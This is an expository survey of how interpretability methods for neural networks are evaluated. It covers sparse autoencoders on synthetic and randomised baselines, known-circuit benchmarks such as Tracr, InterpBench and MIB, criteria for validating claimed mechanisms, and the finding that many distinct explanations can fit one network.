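Mathematicians studied the recovery of sparse sums, called dictionary learning, long before anyone applied it to language models. If the directions are known and every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* features, that sum is unique whenever any 2*k* features are linearly independent. Subtracting two different descriptions of the same activation would give a combination of at most 2*k* features equal to zero, which independence rules out.

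Learning the directions themselves is harder. Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in 2012 that an efficient algorithm can exactly recover them if there are as many directions as dimensions and the coefficients are random and sparse enough. Superposition violates the first condition because, by definition, it involves more directions than dimensions. Other results show the general problem is NP-hard.

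Real activations may break other conditions. Concepts such as "fruit" and "lemon" do not occur independently. Some features may be curved surfaces or regions instead of single directions. Rare features appear in few training examples, and an SAE usually has fewer latents than the network has features. Even when the data determine the correct solution, gradient descent may converge to a different one.

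### Tests with known features

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested SAEs on artificial activations, each made by adding up a few directions from a known list. They scored recovery by averaging each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any SAE direction. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test and found almost perfect recovery, provided that the SAE had enough latents and λ was neither too low nor too high. Researchers can't use this score to tune λ on a real model, because computing it requires knowing the true features.

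The early tests were also easier than the real problem. They typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), while SAEs in practice often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each of four SAE designs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. In one version of the data, every feature was active 0.625% of the time. In the other, which is closer to real networks, frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

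| Feature frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 99.9% | Almost none (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) |
| Long-tailed | 43% | 7–9% |

Explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures, did not reveal the failures. It was about 0.67 for the three designs that failed in the first version. It was 0.71 for all four designs in the second version, although TopK had found about five times as many features as the others.

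The long tail of feature frequencies partly explains this. With these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9% of features produce 50 to 59% of all activity, so an SAE that learns only those reconstructs much of it. Recovering the rare features adds very little to the score.

That cannot explain the version with equal frequencies, where BatchTopK learned almost nothing and still scored 0.67. It could score that high because it had 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this for 20 rounds would leave only about 8%, if every round worked equally well. An SAE's encoder chooses its latents all at once, which is less effective than this step-by-step search, but it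 can evidently still score well with the wrong directions.

TopK succeeded in the same test, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other three designs must have failed in training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but do not test this.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, which real concepts are not. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, like "lemon" under "fruit", and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

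Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and computed its F1 score, which is high only if the latent fires whenever the feature is present and rarely otherwise. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. The regressions had the advantage of training with the correct labels, but their score shows that a linear detector could have found nearly all of these features. Because every feature in these data is a direction, they conclude that the shortfall comes from the SAEs. The shortage of latents is also partly responsible, since it encourages an SAE to put several features into one latent, but they regard coping with that shortage as part of the problem a good SAE should solve.

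An experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso supports the explanation of how wrong directions can reconstruct well. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained more of the variance but recovered the features less accurately. The other designs explained less of the variance, as expected when features overlap more.

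The rankings of designs are less certain. Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last in feature recovery. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Until someone explains the reversal, neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing an SAE for a real model.

### Baselines with frozen random parts

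No list of true features exists for real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs outperform versions whose training was restricted. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they froze the encoder at random values, so the inputs each latent responds to were random. In the third, "soft-frozen", they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

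They compared the SAEs on three standard tests besides reconstruction:

- *Interpretability.* A language model reads up to 15 passages that activate a latent strongly and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the latent.
- *Sparse probing.* A simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing scores 0.5.
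- *Causal editing.* The experimenter replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should change the country the model gives for Paris, but not the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving the rest alone.

The headline results were 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These are the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on two models, each with about 160 active latents:

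| | Gemma-2-2B: explained variance | Gemma-2-2B: probing | Gemma-2-2B: editing | Llama-3-8B: probing | Llama-3-8B: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

No single baseline matches the full SAE on everything. On Gemma, the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs of each kind. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match full SAEs overall, though the gaps are much smaller than one would hope for between learned and random parts.

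The editing scores on Llama are almost useless for judging the SAEs. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the target and 1 for leaving the rest alone, for an average of 0.5, and all four Llama scores are close to that. One JumpReLU baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained version.

Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. In the two baselines with restricted decoders, the encoder trained freely and could have learned to detect real concepts. The baseline with a frozen encoder is a fairer control for these tests, and it did worse, with a probing score of 0.64 on Gemma and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

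The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because its latents can learn a good deal about a feature without pointing straight at it. Korznikov and colleagues put the chance that any given feature lies within even one latent's permitted range at below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

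### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE, as the sanity checks for saliency maps had done with image classifiers. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had the weights from before training. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, and the team tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the words that activated those latents.

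In the larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly. The gap was clearer in smaller models. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which left no consistent information about the word.

An SAE can find interpretable latents in a random network because the network's input already has structure. If the word vectors are sparse sums *x* = *Dz*, multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse coefficients *z* but different directions. An SAE can therefore still find a latent for "lemon" after the random layer. Its latents would describe the text correctly without showing anything the network had learned.

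Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not show when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, which suggests more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models because most latents responded to only one word or a few.

Researchers can use board games to test SAEs against at least some known concepts, because the record of moves gives the position of every piece. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. This supports SAEs only for concepts that someone thought to list. Heap and colleagues add that rare words tend to correspond to distinct meanings, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. A random network therefore has less structure in its input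 to preserve in chess than in language.

There are few published replies. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says that Karvonen, Marks and other researchers consider the results valid but partly due to the procedure for describing latents. Heap and colleagues have moved closer to this view. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the version presented at ICLR in 2026 has a title about the metrics.

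### Faults in the metrics

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which he had helped to write. On SynthSAEBench, he could build a perfect SAE from the true features and check whether it got the best score.

Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier. On this metric, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. At its usual setting, its scores did not correlate with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones (−0.03). With 500 deleted latents, scores on both metrics fell as SAEs for a real language model were trained more. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

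Sparse probing did better in that its scores rose with SAE quality. But they reached a ceiling too early, so an SAE with mediocre features could still score high. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE, from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used. For probing with a single latent, he estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Averaging over three training runs reduces the noise, but the test could still easily miss a real advantage for trained SAEs.

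This supports the defence that the metrics are at fault and SAEs may be better than they look. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. But the defence also weakens the evidence that SAEs work, because researchers had relied on the same metrics to show it. Nor does it apply to the synthetic experiments, which compared the SAEs' directions with the true features without using these metrics.

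### Features that recur across seeds and data

Another way to test a feature without ground truth is to train a second SAE and check whether the feature appears there too. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random initializations shared only about 30% of their features.

An observation by Korznikov and colleagues may help explain this. After 5% of training, one of their SAEs had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. If many directions stay near their starting points, SAEs that start from different points will learn different features. They report these measurements only for the first tenth of training, so the directions may have moved further later.

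More data makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one and counted those that matched closely. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of close matches rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so two SAEs can be about equally good at reconstruction with almost no features in common.

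The unmatched features may be less arbitrary than they appear from these percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall into groups that span the same low-dimensional spaces each time. In two dimensions, for example, one SAE might use north and east and another north-east and south-east, which span the same plane. A researcher who wants to know what information a layer holds could use either SAE, but one who wants to label a single latent has no reason to choose one SAE's directions over the other's.

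Ghosh and colleagues also prove when agreement should be expected. Let *D* and *D*′ be the decoder directions of an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a fixed fraction of it. As the data grow, the distance

min over reorderings *P* of ‖*D* − *D*′*P*‖

shrinks to zero, and so does the same distance for the encoders. The theorem assumes that both SAEs have the same training objective, that their losses on the data approach the same long-run loss, that training finds the best solution, and that this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. The last two assumptions are the ones that the seed experiments call into question.

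Even if all four hold, the theorem guarantees only that the two SAEs match each other. Both would converge on whatever minimises the loss, which in the lemon example is the wrong pair of latents, so every run would return a "fruit" latent that does not activate on lemons.

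## Transformers built to contain a known circuit, from 2023

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have too many weights to set by hand as in *AttributionLab*. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a working transformer. A researcher can run an explanation method on that transformer and compare the result with the code.

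### From a program to attention heads

The code is in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to match what transformers can do. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. RASP represents attention with a *select-aggregate* operation, which, for each position, selects a set of positions and averages their values. It represents MLPs with *elementwise* operations, which change the value at every position.

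The main example in *Tracr* computes what share of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the program produces these values:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The compiler turns the first line into an MLP that writes 1 wherever the letter is "x" and the other two lines into one attention head. For each position, the head gives a score of 100 to that position and earlier ones, and 0 to later ones. Softmax exponentiates these scores and scales the results to add up to 1, so the later positions get almost no weight and the others get equal weights. At the fourth letter, each of the four letters has a weight of ¼, so the head averages the MLP's values of 1, 0, 0 and 1 to get ½.

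This transformer stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, mainly the letter and its place in the sequence, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions throughout the network, so a reader can follow the program by looking at the activations.

Compiled models are much tidier than trained networks. Their weights are mostly zero, their attention is all or nothing, and no dimension represents two things at once, so there is no superposition. A method could succeed on compiled models by exploiting this tidiness. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity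 of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original model used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model apparently encoded the position as a single number. Because the compressed model no longer followed the code exactly, the code was no longer a reliable ground truth.

### Training a network to follow a program

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to train a network's internal parts to behave like the parts of a program. It builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and others introduced in 2022.

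One of their programs computes the share of opening brackets so far minus the share of closing brackets. Suppose the researcher assigns one attention head to each share. At the end of "(()(", the shares are ¾ and ¼, so the output is ½. At the end of "())(", both shares are ½, so the output is 0. Copying the opening share from the second run into the first gives ½ − ¼ = ¼, which neither run produces alone. If the head assigned to the opening share does hold it, copying that head's activation from the second run into the first should also make the transformer return ¼.

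The training repeats three steps, adjusting the weights after each:

1. Pick two inputs and a variable in the program. Copy the variable's value from the second run into the first, do the same with the matching component of the transformer, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. Pick a component outside the circuit and copy its activation from the second run into the first. Penalise any departure from the correct output for the first input.
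3. Run the transformer without copying anything, and penalise wrong outputs.

The second step is new, and Gupta and colleagues call the resulting method *strict* interchange intervention training. Without this step, components outside the circuit can do part of the computation even if the assigned components pass every test. In networks trained without it, swapping the activations of some outside components often changed the output. In the 17 strictly trained networks they examined, no outside component changed the output on more than 9% of inputs when its activations were swapped, and most never changed it.

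The latest version of InterpBench has 86 models. 85 of them implement RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 from TracrBench. The remaining model performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". The published comparison of discovery methods uses 16 of the RASP models. For the 69 RASP models added later, the second step swaps about half of the components outside the circuit at once. This makes the network less likely to develop backup components, which some real language models have.

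### How natural the trained models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks. For the program that counts "x", they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare the distribution of weights in one layer with the ordinary network's. The divergence was 0.16 for the strictly trained model and 6.87 for the compiled one.

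They also ran a circuit-discovery method on each kind of model, disabled the components it rejected, and recorded the accuracy at different thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' results was 0.80 for strictly trained models and 0.57 for compiled ones. The strictly trained models therefore resemble ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's compiled models do, but the ordinary networks in this comparison were also tiny and each performed only one task.

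The known circuit is also exact only for the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero in the bracket model, the median component outside the circuit changed the output on 75% of inputs. The strictness penalty allows an outside component to add a constant to the output, because swapping activations between two inputs leaves the constant in place, whereas setting the component to zero removes it. The team acknowledges that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but notes that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

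### Scoring a method against known edges

A discovery method usually gives every edge (a connection between two components) an importance score, and the researcher keeps the edges that score above a threshold. If the circuit is known, the researcher can count true positives (kept edges that belong to the circuit) and false positives (kept edges that don't). Suppose a network has 20 edges, 4 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks those four 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th.

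| Edges kept | True positives | False positives | Share of circuit found | Share of other edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. Here the circuit edge ranks higher in 56 of 64 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5. The score can be high even when the circuit is hard to extract. In this example, finding all four circuit edges means accepting six wrong ones.

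Gupta and colleagues scored five methods in this way:

- *ACDC* works backwards from the output, intervening on one edge at a time and removing it if the effect is below a threshold.
- *Edge attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once.
- A variant averages the gradients over several points between two inputs, borrowing the idea of Integrated Gradients.
- *Subnetwork probing* learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many.
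- Another version of subnetwork probing does the same for edges.

ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them (*p* = 0.10). ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (*p* = 0.0004). Its advantage over subnetwork probing on edges is doubtful, because the *p*-value of 0.03 comes from one of ten pairwise comparisons and a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method only 54% of the time. Plain edge attribution patching came last.

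An earlier comparison had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but it relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as the IOI circuit that Kevin Wang and others found in GPT-2 small. That circuit leaves out the model's first MLP because Wang and others had not studied it. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping this MLP's activation changed the output on 99.9% of inputs, so the comparison would have penalized a method for correctly including it.

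### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Nobody knows the true edges of a real language model, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on four such models and added one with a planted IOI circuit. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. On the real models, it measures how well a circuit *C* reproduces the full network *N*:

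*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* is the strength of the preference for the right answer and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full network. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* for circuits of many sizes. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower is better. Because the size runs from 0 to 100% of the network's edges, half of this range consists of circuits that keep more than half the edges.

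These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| As above, with gradients integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
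| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Information flow routes, a method that uses the similarity between one component's output and another's input instead of interventions, did about as well as attribution patching on the planted circuit but much worse on the real models. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it tests each edge separately and because its slowness limited it to fewer examples. Fewer examples should mainly add noise and pull the score towards 0.5, so its score of 0.28 suggests a more systematic cause.

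The columns also measure different things, so the disagreement may not be caused by planting. A set of edges can reproduce a model's output without being the set the model relies on, a problem with its own literature. Small differences in the first column also mean little, because it comes from a single model on which three sets of random scores averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

MIB also tests methods that look for a particular variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in addition. If a model carries as people do, copying the carry from "30+47" into "17+25" should change its answer from 42 to 32, because the first sum has nothing to carry. On Llama-3.1, a method that learns directions using this test as its training signal produced the expected answer 54% of the time, averaged over layers. Selecting among ordinary neurons gave 47%, and among sparse-autoencoder latents 38%.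 Across its tasks, MIB found latents no better than neurons. The test assumes that the model uses a carry, so a low score may mean that the model adds another way.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of a competition MIB opened to outside teams in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several existing methods helped, and so did discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The second approach, combined with other changes to edge selection, matched or slightly improved on the best distances for IOI on GPT-2 and Qwen. On one multiple-choice task with Llama, its distance was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues give no planted-circuit score for any of the new methods, so these results show only how well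 the circuits reproduce behaviour.

In Llama, one team's non-linear methods raised the score for finding the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible non-linear methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gain as a discovery about the model.

### What a failure on a planted circuit means

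The main objection to planted circuits is that a method may succeed on them and fail on a language model. Lindner and colleagues accept this and call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar". Each InterpBench model performs one small task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the InterpBench models have too few features for the results to be informative.

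They reply that failure is still informative, because a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny network with one task will not give faithful results on the largest language models. But planted circuits are not easier in every respect, so failure on them is not a strong reason to drop a method. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. That may explain why plain attribution patching, which relies on gradients, came last on InterpBench but was close to the best on several of MIB's real models. Exact patching shows a similar reversal between the planted circuit and GPT-2.

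Before rejecting a method for failing on a planted circuit, a researcher therefore needs to check whether a quirk of the construction caused the failure. It would help to run the method on both compiled and strictly trained versions of the same program, because the two have different quirks, so a method that failed on both would be hard to defend.

### Conditions for a claimed mechanism

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, first posted in 2024, work in the opposite direction. They start with a network trained in the ordinary way and a program that someone claims describes it, and set conditions that the claim must meet. They divide both into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the program's terms, and a function γ translates back. The claim must satisfy four axioms at every step *i*, each on all but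 a small share ε of inputs:

| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after step *i*, and the program's state after running from the start to step *i* |
| Component equivalence | The network's translated state after step *i*, and the result of applying only the program's step *i* to the network's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the program replaces steps 1 to *i* |
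| Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the program replaces only step *i* |

The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step passes the component test at ε = 5%, but the whole program could be wrong on half of all inputs. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs, so their result is statistical, unlike the proofs for certified circuits.

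The axioms were tested on a two-layer transformer trained to solve 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (*a* or *b*) and (*b* or not *c*), and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas, which had ten clauses and up to five variables.

The first layer appears to gather each clause's two terms in one place. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden units matter, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Any one of these units can push the output to "satisfiable". Five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so the network in effect checks them all.

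Palumbo and colleagues wrote two accounts of the 34 units. In the simpler one, a unit switches on if the formula is true under any assignment on that unit's list. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to switch a unit off. The upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence, were:

| Test of the program up to the 34 units | Simpler account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
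| Predicted state of the units is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the network's steps changes its answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| As above, without amplified activations | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simpler account preserves the network's answers better but describes its units less accurately, getting at least one of the 34 wrong for almost a third of formulas. A researcher who tested only the output would have chosen this account, which is a good argument for the two equivalence axioms.

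The last row shows a weakness in that the researcher's choice of translations can decide whether a claim passes. Palumbo and colleagues count a unit as on when its activation exceeds 0.5, but γ sets an "on" unit's activation to 2 when translating back. Without this amplification, the replacements changed far more answers.

The choice of α matters just as much in their other example, a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. Neel Nanda and others had explained how the network does this as a calculation with sines and cosines. For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation, and the explanation matched on every test input. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place and compared them directly, ε was 1.

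Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Gupta and colleagues argue that any procedure for checking circuits should first be shown to distinguish true circuits from false ones. Researchers could use InterpBench to test the axioms in this way, by writing a false account of a planted circuit, choosing the translations most favourable to it, and checking whether it still satisfies the axioms.

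## Whether there is one correct explanation of a network, from 2021

Planted circuits, such as those in InterpBench, provide ground truth because researchers chose in advance which components should perform the computation. No one makes that choice for an ordinarily trained network, and several contradictory explanations of it may pass the same tests. This can happen even with a single model whose weights are fully known, so it differs from the problem of many equally accurate models.

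### Early warnings

In 2021, Bolukbasi and others described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. Researchers often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi and others found that the same neuron could seem to stand for one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A researcher who used only one dataset would see a clear pattern and have no reason to doubt the label.

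In 2023, Makelov and others showed that an intervention can also mislead by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose one layer of a loan model has two units. Unit 1 switches on for certain postcodes but has no effect on later layers. Unit 2 affects later layers but stays at 0 for every real applicant. A researcher suspects that the direction halfway between the units, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, carries the postcode. Copying the component along *v* from an applicant with activations (1, 0) to one with (0, 0) produces (½, ½). Unit 2 is now on, so the decision may change, which would seem to confirm the researcher's guess even though these two units never pass the postcode on in ordinary runs.

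Wu and others published a reply in 2024. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of its arguments: explanations found by such interventions still let people predict and control the model. Both sides have a point, because the researcher in the example can use the direction *v* to change decisions, but an explanation based on *v* is wrong about how the model normally makes them.

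### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria for a good explanation. They call this property identifiability, after the statistical term for parameters that the data can determine uniquely. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

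They tested the two main ways of looking for an explanation:

- *Circuit first.* A circuit passes if it gives the right answer on all the test data when every other component is removed. The researcher then interprets each unit as a logic gate. An interpretation passes if each gate's value can be read from the unit's activation and is consistent with the gates that feed into it.
- *Algorithm first.* The researcher writes a logical formula for XOR and matches its intermediate steps to groups of units. The match passes if swapping a step's value between two runs of the formula always has the same effect on the output as swapping the matching activations in the network. The share of swaps that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

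They found 85 circuits that made no errors. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also listed 56 formulas for XOR and tried to align two of them with the network. Both aligned perfectly, in a combined 159 ways.

A slightly different network shows how two circuits can both be right. It has four hidden units and inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1:

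*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*), *h*₃ = ReLU(*a* + *b*), *h*₄ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

The output is ½(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ − 2*h*₄), and the network answers "true" if this exceeds ¼.

| *a*, *b* | Output of full network | Output with only *h*₁ and *h*₂ | Output with only *h*₃ and *h*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

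The circuit with *h*₁ and *h*₂ computes "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", while the circuit with *h*₃ and *h*₄ computes "at least one, but not both". The two circuits share no units and use different algorithms, but both give the right answer on every input.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. The activation of *h*₃ is 0, 1 or 2, so the unit can be interpreted as OR if any value above 0 counts as "on", or as AND if only 2 does. An interpretation is valid if the later gates can still be computed from it, and a circuit with more units may have many valid combinations of interpretations.

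The counts partly reflect how lenient the criteria are. Adding one superfluous connection to a working circuit can make it count as a second circuit, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only trivially. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits still left more than one explanation.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

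### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The algorithm-first approach needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually use a linear map, so they look for each variable along certain directions in the activations. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that restriction.

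They proved that if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm. Their definitions require the two to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so the theorem concerns how the network reaches its outputs. Two of the assumptions help to explain the result:

- Different inputs produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and a complex enough map can work out the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network never computes them.
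- The activations in a layer can produce any output. After a swap, the map can therefore choose activations that make the rest of the network return whatever the algorithm would return.

When a researcher uses a non-linear map to align a network with an algorithm, the map can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models with random weights. The models could not identify indirect objects, but a non-linear map aligned them with an algorithm for the task at 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

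A perfect score is therefore evidence about the network only if the map is restricted. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Arad and colleagues raised the same concern about the non-linear methods entered in the MIB competition.

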